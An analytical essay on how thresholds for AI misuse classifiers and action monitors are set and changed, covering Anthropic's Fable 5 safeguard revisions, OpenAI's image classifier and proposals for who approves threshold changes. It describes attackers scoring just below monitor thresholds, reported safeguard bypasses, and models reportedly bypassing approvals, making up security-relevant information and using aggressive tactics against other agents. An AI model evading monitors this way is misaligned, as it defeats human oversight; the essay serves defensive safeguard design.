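Unlike a disease, an attacker can also adapt to the test. The Dutch programme can publish its cut-off of 47 without affecting how much tumours bleed, but an attacker who learned a monitor's threshold would try to score just below it. Raising the threshold could then let through more attacks than the old scores predict, because attackers would move into the newly unflagged range. The German idea of screening only the riskier groups would have a similar weakness in a monitor, because an attacker can open an account that looks low-risk, whereas a patient's country of origin is fixed.

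Medical screening programmes also have better ways to discover their mistakes. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and the Netherlands has a national registry that records the diagnosis whether or not the person took part in screening. No such registry exists for dangerous actions by AI agents. If an agent copies confidential data without anybody noticing, the company may never learn that its monitor missed something.

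Finally, the diseases were fairly common among the people with positive tests. The Manila project needed about seven tests to find each case at a cut-off of 28, while reviewers in the worked example open about 150 alerts for each dangerous action they find. The Manila project could also compare cut-offs because it had 340 cases, but a company concerned mainly with its worst incidents may have almost no cases to count. The four incidents Anthropic found in its search of transcripts are far too few to estimate how many a higher threshold would miss.

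## AI companies' changes to deployed safeguards

AI companies can change a safeguard much faster than a screening programme can change its cut-off, but they usually publish less about the resulting errors. One fairly well-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic changed the model's safeguards three times that summer and again for its successor, Fable 5.1.

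These safeguards are misuse classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. An action monitor looks for dangerous actions by the model itself, whether or not a user asked for them. The same arithmetic applies to setting thresholds for both.

| 2026 | Change | Published figures | Missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with very broad classifiers | At least 95% of sessions unaffected; 407 of 410 hacking tests flagged | False-positive rate |
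| June 11 | A hidden safeguard becomes visible | About 0.03% of traffic affected by the hidden version | Any figure for the visible version |
| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | One known bypass blocked in over 99% of cases | Size of the rise in false positives |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology interventions | Effect on misses |
| Later | Narrower cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session | Effect on misses |

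### The cautious launch

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5's new classifiers flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Trusted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

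Three changes since earlier launches were reasons to lower the threshold. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, which made a miss more harmful. Its hacking abilities were also likely to attract more attackers, which would raise the base rate. And a fallback is less disruptive to a harmless user than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. If a fallback is a tenth as disruptive as a refusal, that alone would lower the best threshold in the worked example by about 0.77.

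According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Of the events in Fable's history, this looks most like a deliberately low threshold.

The margin also gives some protection against attackers who disguise their requests. If a disguise lowers the mean score of dangerous actions in the worked example from 3 to 2, the detection rate at a threshold of 2.27 falls from 77% to 39%. Lowering the threshold to 1.27 would restore the 77% detection rate but raise false alarms from 11,600 to about 102,000 a day.

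Anthropic went further in biology and blocked almost all queries. This was more like using a very broad category than setting a low threshold, because a question could trigger the classifier just by being about biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Temporarily blocking biology queries was probably less disruptive than that delay, since it affected only some users.

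### What the launch figures show

Anthropic told reporters at launch that some harmless requests might be blocked at first. It also reported that at least 95% of sessions ran without a fallback, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). False alarms therefore caused fallbacks in at most 5% of sessions, but most of those fallbacks could still have been mistakes. If exactly 5% of sessions had a fallback and 1 session in 1,000 was harmful, at least 98% of the sessions with a fallback were harmless.

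Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a test in which the model has to write attacks on known software flaws. The purpose of these runs was not disguised. When an automated attacker tried to get around the safeguards, it completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards.

The *System Card* also reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of sensitive but harmless prompts through the developer interface, and 0.49% on Claude.ai. These rates seem inconsistent with users' experience because they count refusals. Fallbacks were switched on in the test, so a harmless prompt that Opus answered instead of Fable 5 probably didn't count as an error.

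Users noticed the fallbacks anyway. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the over-blocking as a running joke and includes reports from some users that harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task. These complaints show that false alarms were common enough to annoy people, but they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

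### Making a hidden safeguard visible

One of the launch safeguards was invisible and was meant to stop other developers from using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models. Anthropic originally said, in a description Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, that the safeguard would quietly make Fable 5's answers to these requests less useful, for example by altering the prompt, rather than hand the requests to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

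Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden intervention with a visible fallback to Opus. This changed the response to a flag, which affects both false positives and misses. Nothing suggests that the base rate or the harm from a miss had changed in those two days.

A false alarm probably does less harm when the fallback is visible, because a researcher can switch to another tool. If the answers quietly get worse instead, the researcher may waste days looking for the cause. But a visible fallback also shows competitors which requests to rephrase, much as real-time blocking did in the tests of self-assessment. To catch the rephrased requests, the classifier has to flag more borderline ones. Both effects favour a lower threshold, so making the fallback visible is likely to produce more false positives.

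It is hard to tell how much the false-positive rate rose. The hidden version's rate could be no higher than its estimated intervention rate of 0.03%, since false alarms can't outnumber interventions. In the revised *System Card*, Anthropic says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

### The return in July

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier.

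Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A lower threshold would produce fewer misses and more false alarms, as would a classifier that has learned to flag anything resembling the reported technique. Anthropic says it trained the classifier to target that behaviour, which favours the second explanation, but the published figures are consistent with both.

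It would have helped to know how many false alarms the old classifier would have produced if its threshold had been low enough to also catch 99% of these requests. Even then, the 99% would apply only to a known technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch.

Whether the cost of a miss had changed is also debatable. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so by its account this bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But the company had just lost the use of its best model for more than two weeks, and another embarrassing miss could have been very expensive for Anthropic even if it did little harm to anyone else. A cost ratio based on the company's losses would then justify a lower threshold than one based on harm to the public.

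After the episode, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. It has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The first two are mostly about the cost of a miss, and the last two about how quickly the base rate could rise. A bypass that is already widely known and works on the first try could make the base rate surge within days, so there may be no time to estimate the new rate before acting. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

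### The August change in biology

On August 7, Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 would now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

Anthropic gave no sign that it thought biological misuse had become rarer or less harmful. Each false alarm was probably slightly less disruptive, since the fallback model was newer. None of this would justify a higher threshold. The main change was that Anthropic had spent several weeks working on the classifier.

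Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Rewriting the rules changes what counts as blocked content, and retraining may also make the classifier better at recognising it. The same request can get a different score after a rewrite of the rules, so the old and new thresholds aren't points on the same scale, even though Anthropic's diagram shows the change as a boundary sliding along a line from harmless to harmful.

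An 85% cut could come from a higher threshold alone, without any improvement in the classifier. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 2.27 to about 2.93 would also remove 85% of alerts, but it would increase missed dangerous actions from 23 to 47. To rule out this explanation, Anthropic would need to publish both classifiers' detection rates on the same dangerous requests. It reports only that the new one would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

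The 85% figure suggests that precision was low at launch. If none of the fallbacks that disappeared involved a dangerous request, at most 15% of the original fallbacks were correct. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later describes the 85% as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the figure covers only those requests, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%, and the 15% limit on precision no longer holds.

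### Allowing what used to be blocked

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, partly because the model is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities. It is still not allowed to write code to exploit them.

Allowing vulnerability searches that were previously blocked changes what counts as a violation, so it can reduce alerts without any improvement in the classifier. Suppose the old safeguards made 1,000 interventions, of which 400 were for vulnerability searches, 590 for ordinary coding and 10 for attempts to write exploits. Allowing the searches would remove 400 interventions, and the classifier would reach a 60% reduction by no longer flagging about a third of the 590 ordinary coding requests. If the searches made up 600 of the 1,000, the classifier wouldn't have to improve at all. Anthropic doesn't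 say how much of the reduction came from allowing the searches and how much came from improving the classifier.

The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. A blocked vulnerability search was a correct detection under the old rules and became a false positive only under the new ones. Error rates from before and after such a change are comparable only if both use the same definition of "dangerous".

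The bypass that led to the July classifier mainly involved getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, but within months Anthropic had decided to allow most of that behaviour. The company seems to have concluded that the searches were more useful to defenders than to attackers, which amounts to a lower estimate of the harm from missing such a request.

Anthropic lets vetted biologists and security professionals apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards. These users are probably less likely than the general public to have harmful aims, and blocking them does more damage because they work on the restricted subjects every day. Both are good reasons for a higher threshold. The group also has an entry check, unlike groups that anyone can join by opening an account, although a determined attacker might still get through it or steal a member's login.

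### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and made it free to vetted organisations. The accompanying model card documents the classifier's performance (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, because the new classifier would find about as many abusive images with only 52% as many flags.

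With a higher threshold, the old tool would normally have missed more abusive images, so the comparison is good evidence that the new classifier is better, provided the two tools find about the same number. Developers could reasonably choose a version for launch in a similar way, by setting each candidate's threshold so that all of them find the same number of dangerous cases and then picking the one with the fewest flags.

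How much false alarms fell depends on the old tool's precision, which isn't in the news report. They fell by 53% if 10% of the old flags were correct, and by 80% if 40% were.

A comparison like this doesn't require knowing how many abusive images there are. Both classifiers run on the same images, so if each finds 400, their detection rates are equal, whether the true total is 500 or 5,000. Reviewers only need to check images that at least one classifier flags. The operator of an action monitor could do the same by running a new monitor silently beside the old one and reviewing the alerts from both. In the worked example, the old monitor would catch about 540 dangerous actions in a week of ordinary days, enough for a fairly precise comparison. The comparison would not reveal dangerous actions that both monitors miss.

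### Precision in live traffic

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline on labelled images and online on real uploads. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that OpenAI trained and tested the model on restricted data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Abusive images are presumably far more common in such data than among ordinary uploads, so precision should be lower online even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

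Other safeguards can lower a classifier's precision further by catching some of the abuse first. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of others. If 1 in 1,000 uploads is abusive, its precision is 44%. Many platforms first compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. If that step removes 80% of the abusive images, only about 1 in 5,000 of the remaining uploads is abusive, and the classifier's precision drops to 14% even if its detection and false-positive rates stay the same.

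A platform's harmless images may also differ from those in the test set, which would change the false-positive rate.

Early users of the classifier reported very different results, partly because they measured different things. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal, an AI company, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. This figure is the precision only for flags above a high threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit found a detection rate of 90% for cases involving drawings or animations. Other platforms can't infer their own precision from these figures, so each has to measure it and set its threshold accordingly.

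OpenAI's card also shows that one threshold can protect some groups much less than others. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal detected about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate for images tagged as showing Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high.

Lowering the threshold for everyone could close this gap, but it would cause many more false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold would have to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations to raise detection for Black children to 84.5%. If the false-positive rate started at 0.1%, this would produce about nine times as many false alarms. Improving the training data would probably be a better remedy. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers have the same problem,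 because their developers don't publish model cards.

### Can misuse classifiers replace action monitors?

A misuse classifier can catch some dangerous conduct by the model itself. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards begin with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and Anthropic trained them mainly on long agentic tasks. If the model started writing an exploit that nobody had asked for, these safeguards might well flag it.

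However, they would probably react too slowly to prevent an irreversible action. In the ExploitBench runs, they raised the flag after an average of 27 turns. That may be early enough to stop a user from obtaining a finished exploit, but an agent can delete a database in a single turn.

The bigger limitation is that a classifier that looks for requests about biology or hacking can miss a model behaving badly while doing harmless work. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5 during internal use before its release and found that it sometimes bypassed restrictions to complete a task, or made up information that could matter for security. In one case, agents that shared computing resources used aggressive tactics against one another while working on mathematics problems.

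An action monitor can't start with a very broad category the way Anthropic did in biology. Most people can use Fable 5 without asking about viruses, but an agent that may not edit files or run commands can't do most of its work. The monitor has to distinguish dangerous edits from ordinary ones immediately, so a company launching a more capable agent has less room to be cautious at first and refine the monitor later.

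Detection rates are also harder to measure for action monitors than for misuse classifiers. A company can test a misuse classifier by paying people to attack it. In a public contest on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, participants made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded on only two tasks, without finding any general bypass. Action monitors are meant to catch misbehavior that the model starts on its own, which testers cannot produce on demand. Testers can start a task with harmful steps already written in and see whether the model continues, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5, but Anthropic treats such results as weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

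Finally, the model may respond to the monitor. Anthropic reports that in testing, Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approvals and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent is told why, so it learns during normal work what an outside attacker would have to discover by trial and error. If the agent then finds another way to reach the same dangerous result, lowering the threshold helps only if the new approach also looks suspicious.

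Among changes to action monitors, those to auto mode are the closest parallel to the Fable history. After Apollo Research's attacks, Anthropic cut the classifier's miss rate mainly by giving it more context. Anthropic doesn't report moving the threshold, so this case provides no direct evidence of how such a move would trade misses against false alarms in practice.

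## Who should be able to move a threshold

It matters who sets a threshold because misses and false alarms often harm different people, and whoever sets it may be affected by only one kind of error. The screening project in Manila chose its own cut-off, while national officials chose the one in the Netherlands. In Michigan, a hospital committee paused the sepsis alarm. Anthropic itself decided how cautious Fable 5's safeguards should be.

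### Who pays for each error

False alarms mostly affect people close to the company. Users lose time when the monitor interrupts their work, reviewers have more to read, and the company loses revenue if customers leave. Some misses also hurt the company, for example when an agent deletes its production database. Others hurt outsiders, such as the organisations whose systems Claude entered during security tests.

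Suppose that in the worked example a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but the company bears only a tenth of the harm from misses and the full cost of false alarms. If it considers only its own costs, it will use a cost ratio of 100, and its best threshold will be about 3.04 instead of 2.27.

| Ordinary day, costs in false alarms | Threshold 2.27 | Threshold 3.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 23 | 51 |
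| False alarms | 11,600 | 1,200 |
| Cost to the company | 13,900 | 6,300 |
| Cost to outsiders | 21,000 | 46,300 |
| Total cost | 34,900 | 52,600 |

The higher threshold more than halves the company's own costs but raises the total by about half.

A company that ignores some of the harm to others sets its threshold too high only if it ignores a larger share of the harm from misses than of the cost of false alarms. If it counts a tenth of the harm from misses and half of the cost of false alarms, it will use a ratio of 200 and a threshold of about 2.80. If it ignores the same share of both, it will choose 2.27, the same threshold it would choose if it counted everything.

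### Do liability and reputation correct this?

One reply is that companies do pay for the harm they cause to outsiders, through lawsuits and lost customers. If victims always recovered their full losses, the company would count all the harm from misses and choose a threshold of 2.27.

But victims first have to notice the harm and trace it to an agent. If they do this one time in five, and the company bears no other cost from misses, it will again use a ratio of 200. Courts could make up for this by awarding five times the damage, but they would need to know how many misses nobody discovers, which is very hard to measure. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so liability works least well for the worst disasters.

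Reputation depends on the errors people can see, and users notice false alarms every day, while many misses never become public. When a miss does become public, it can damage the company more than the miss itself harmed anyone. Anthropic, for example, lost the use of Fable 5 for more than two weeks over a bypass that, by its own account, gave attackers almost nothing new. Fear of such episodes could even lead a company to set a threshold too low. Liability and reputation therefore make companies take misses more seriously, but there is little reason to expect them to produce the right cost ratio.

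Competition can push companies to loosen their safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for using this argument to abandon many earlier commitments. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also allowed the company to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. These policies concern whether to release a model, but a company could use the same argument to raise a monitor's threshold when a rival's agents interrupt users less often.

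### Four possible deciders

The team that runs the monitor can act fastest and knows the most about it. Its members may know that scores jumped after last night's software update, or that reviewers are two days behind. But they see the backlog every day and rarely learn what the monitor missed. If managers judge the team by its backlog or by user complaints, it has an incentive to raise the threshold and may never find out about the additional misses that result.

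A separate safety team can weigh misses without being blamed for the backlog. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The weakness of both arrangements is that the final decision involves executives who are also responsible for revenue.

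A company could instead fix an automatic rule in advance. People can then debate the rule when nothing urgent is happening, and nobody can pressure the decider during a crisis. However, the rule will only work in situations its authors anticipated. Suppose it lowers the threshold to 1.50 whenever alerts reach 12,360 a day. This would be right in a surge, but a small drift in harmless scores can produce the same number of alerts, and lowering the threshold would then roughly double the total cost. An attacker could also trigger the rule to overwhelm the reviewers.

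A regulator or other outside authority has no revenue at stake and can count all the harm to third parties. But it is slow, and it can't sensibly impose one threshold on everybody. The World Health Organization, for example, found that the accuracy of tuberculosis software varied substantially between settings, even with the same product and threshold.

The authority could set the cost ratio and let each company work out its own threshold. It would then also have to check each company's estimate of the base rate, because the base rate and the cost ratio have the same effect in the cost-weighted rule. A company that accepted a ratio of 1,000 but underestimated the base rate tenfold would set its threshold at 3.04, the same as if it had ignored nine tenths of the harm.

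| Decider | Speed | Knowledge of local conditions | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring team | Minutes | Very good | Wants fewer alerts and complaints | Weak unless it has to record changes |
| Separate safety team | Hours or days | Good | Works for the same executives | To executives and the board |
| Automatic rule | Immediate | Limited to what its authors foresaw | None when it acts, but its authors may have one | Falls on whoever approved the rule |
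| Outside authority | Weeks or months | Poor | Little financial interest | To courts or the public |

None of the four does well on everything, so it makes sense to split the decision. Someone with no stake in the number of alerts could set the cost ratio and approve a rule for moving the threshold, and people closer to the monitor could apply that rule.

### Changing approved medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already divides decisions about medical AI in roughly this way. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The plan has three parts:

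- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. If the manufacturer makes other changes or departs from the protocol, it will probably need to apply again. The FDA issued the current version of this guidance, with the same three parts, in August 2025.

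One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles an AI monitor. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this as long as the detection rate "remains within a pre-specified non-inferiority margin" of the original, meaning it may fall only by an amount agreed beforehand.

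The example doesn't cover a change to the threshold alone, but a margin of this kind would allow one. With a margin of five percentage points, the company in the worked example could raise its threshold from 2.27 to about 2.43. The detection rate would fall from 77% to 72%, and false alarms would drop by about a third, without any improvement in the monitor. Whoever approves the margin should therefore decide whether such a change is acceptable.

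It also matters which version the company compares the new one with. If each update could lower the detection rate by five points relative to the previous version, four updates could bring it down to about 57%. The FDA's example prevents this by comparing the new version with the original device.

Showing that a change stays within the margin takes many dangerous cases. Suppose a company raises its threshold and tests the change on 52 dangerous actions that its monitor used to catch, the same number as the real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode. Even if the monitor still catches all 52, the true loss could be as high as 5.6%.

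Three other parts of the guidance would be useful for monitors. First, the FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". Second, manufacturers have to explain in the plan which local conditions justify a change at one hospital but not at others. Third, the FDA asks whether there will be criteria for returning to an earlier version.

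In another example, a manufacturer retrains its software as planned but has to use a different standard for judging whether the results are right. The FDA would require a new application, even though the plan covered the retraining. By the same logic, a plan for a misuse classifier would stop applying when the company redefined what counts as dangerous, as Anthropic did when it allowed vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1.

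### Local calibration of tuberculosis software

WHO leaves the choice of threshold for computer-assisted tuberculosis detection software to the people who use it. WHO's guidelines call it "essential to calibrate the threshold" for each setting and population. Its 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, is for national tuberculosis programmes and other users of the software. These users test a sample of people with both the software and a laboratory test, calculate the misses and false alarms at each threshold, and choose one according to their goals and acceptable costs.

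Measuring the share of cases a threshold catches is often a lot of work. For software expected to detect 80% of cases, the toolkit recommends a sample with 246 confirmed cases to measure that rate to within five percentage points. If 2% of people have tuberculosis, a programme has to test 12,300 people to find that many. A monitor with a base rate of 0.01% would need about 2.5 million labelled actions.

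WHO suggests collecting known cases separately when the disease is rare, which requires far fewer tests. But known cases may not resemble those that occur in practice, and the same is true of known dangerous actions.

Many programmes probably do something simpler. The Stop TB Partnership lists four ways to choose a threshold: "set and forget", reactive adjustment, repeated calibration, and a full study with the WHO toolkit. Manila's first increase looks most like reactive adjustment.

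It makes sense for a national tuberculosis programme to choose its own threshold because it is responsible for both kinds of error. It pays for unnecessary tests and must treat the patients it missed, who may infect others in the meantime. An AI company also has local knowledge, but it doesn't bear the consequences of its errors in the same way, so WHO's advice better supports letting the company measure its error rates than letting it choose the cost ratio.

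Chen and colleagues would put some controls on local choice. They want evaluations to disclose who selected the operating point. When the software changes, they recommend documented approval and a way to restore the old version. They also think affected communities should help decide what level of performance is acceptable. For an AI monitor, that might mean consulting security researchers, whose harmless work often looks suspicious, and people whom a missed attack could hurt.

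### What AI companies have promised

The leading companies' safety policies mostly cover which risks need safeguards, and are much vaguer about changing a safeguard's operating point. For classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". This promise doesn't define robustness as a detection rate or specify an acceptable false-positive rate. Raising the threshold on the same classifier would presumably break it, but raising the threshold while switching to a better classifier might not. Outsiders could check only if Anthropic published detection rates on the same dangerous requests before and after the change, which it did not do when it narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards.

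Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards as described in its risk reports, or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Those reports come out every three to six months. If the company in the worked example raised its threshold from 2.27 to 2.93 just after one report, it could miss about 4,300 more dangerous actions before the next one.

Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but the policy's section on governance doesn't mention changes to a classifier's threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can request an external review of a risk report and has to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

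OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company complies with a California law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. Before deploying a model, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This record could be a good place to list triggers for moving a threshold, such as a tenfold rise in attacks. But the framework's safeguard provisions don't set a detection rate or a false-positive rate that a classifier has to meet.

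The framework also focuses on very severe harm, such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most misses by an action monitor are far less serious, so a company could follow the framework carefully and still have no rule about who may change the threshold for its coding agents.

### Tighten automatically, loosen with approval

One proposal is to let an automatic rule tighten a safeguard immediately by lowering its threshold, but require a person's approval to raise the threshold again.

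Suppose a trigger lowers the threshold in the worked example from 2.27 to 1.77, the compromise between an ordinary day and a surge. If there is no surge, the change does harm equivalent to about 14,000 false alarms a day, and the reviewers will notice the mistake straight away. During a surge, it prevents harm equivalent to about 97,000 false alarms a day. Automatic tightening is therefore worthwhile if at least 13% of triggers coincide with a surge.

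The same figures justify more caution about raising the threshold, because raising it a day too early costs 97,000, compared with 14,000 for raising it a day too late. Requiring approval also protects the decision from commercial pressure, since someone has to sign a prediction of more misses.

That is also the proposal's main weakness. Few managers will want to sign such a prediction, so the threshold may keep falling and never be raised. If a false trigger lowers it by 0.23, the right adjustment for a doubling of the base rate, the company will have about 20,800 alerts on an ordinary day. After three false triggers, it will have about 57,000.

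The review team can properly examine only 12,000 alerts. If it reads the highest-scoring alerts first, lowering the threshold achieves nothing. If it reads them in the order they arrive, a single false trigger that lowers the threshold does harm. The monitor then flags 83 of the 100 dangerous actions instead of 77, but the team reviews only about 48 of those 83.

Companies can also loosen a safeguard without touching the threshold. If an update lowers every score by 0.5 and the threshold stays at 2.27, the detection rate falls from 77% to 59%. Exempting some users or leaving some logs out of monitoring could have a similar effect. The approval rule should therefore cover any change likely to increase misses. If an update instead raises every score by 0.5, raising the threshold to 2.77 only restores the old balance. The company could approve such corrections in advance, on the condition that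 a test on a fixed set of dangerous and harmless actions confirms that they restore it.

### A rule for the worked example

A company could avoid the ratchet by limiting how far and for how long the threshold can fall automatically. Suppose it arranges for a reserve team that can raise its review capacity from 12,000 to 40,000 alerts a day, but only for 14 days. It could then adopt the following rule:

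- **Triggers:** Either a CUSUM on the number of actions scoring 4.00 or more passes its limit, or engineers give the agents access to a system on a list of high-stakes ones. The second trigger has to come from the permissions system because higher stakes don't show up in the monitor's scores.
- **Automatic step:** The threshold drops from 2.27 to 1.77 and the reserve team starts work. The rule can't lower the threshold any further, because more alerts would exceed even the larger capacity.
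- **Decider:** Within three days, the head of safety checks what set off the trigger and decides whether to keep 1.77, return to 2.27, or find more reviewers and go down to 1.50. This person doesn't manage the reviewers or the product.
- **Expiry date:** The automatic step ends after 14 days. If the head of safety hasn't approved a threshold by then, it stays at 1.77, but the company cuts its agents' activity to about 30% of normal so that the regular reviewers can keep up.

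The last provision discourages delaying the decision. Product managers will want the agents back at full speed, so they have a reason to help the head of safety get the evidence, but they can't get the higher threshold by waiting.

The company should also record the daily errors it expects at each threshold before anyone makes a choice:

| Threshold | Misses, ordinary day | False alarms, ordinary day | Misses, surge | False alarms, surge |
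|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | 23 | 11,600 | 233 | 11,600 |
| 1.77 | 11 | 38,400 | 109 | 38,300 |
| 1.50 | 7 | 66,800 | 67 | 66,700 |

The head of safety should approve raising the threshold from 1.77 back to 2.27 only if the change avoids more false alarms per additional miss than the cost ratio of 1,000. On an ordinary day it avoids about 2,200, so the head of safety should approve it. In a surge it avoids only about 220, so the threshold should stay at 1.77. If new database access has made each miss ten times as costly, the cost ratio is 10,000, and the threshold should stay at 1.77 even on an ordinary day.

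The company can also use the record to check the decision afterwards. At a threshold of 1.77, reviewers who recognised every true alert would find about 89 dangerous actions a day if the trigger was false and about 890 in a real surge. Real reviewers will find fewer, and the reserve team may be less experienced. If reviewers normally recognise 90% of true alerts, they must recognise at least 78% at the lower threshold for the company to catch as many dangerous actions in the surge as it would have at 2.27.

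The rule still depends on the cost ratio, and the head of safety shouldn't be able to change that ratio alone. The board could set it, ideally with an outside reviewer who sees the base-rate estimates and the record of past changes. The company may want to keep the exact threshold secret from attackers, but it could still publish how often the rule took effect, who approved each loosening, and how the expected errors compared with those reviewers found.
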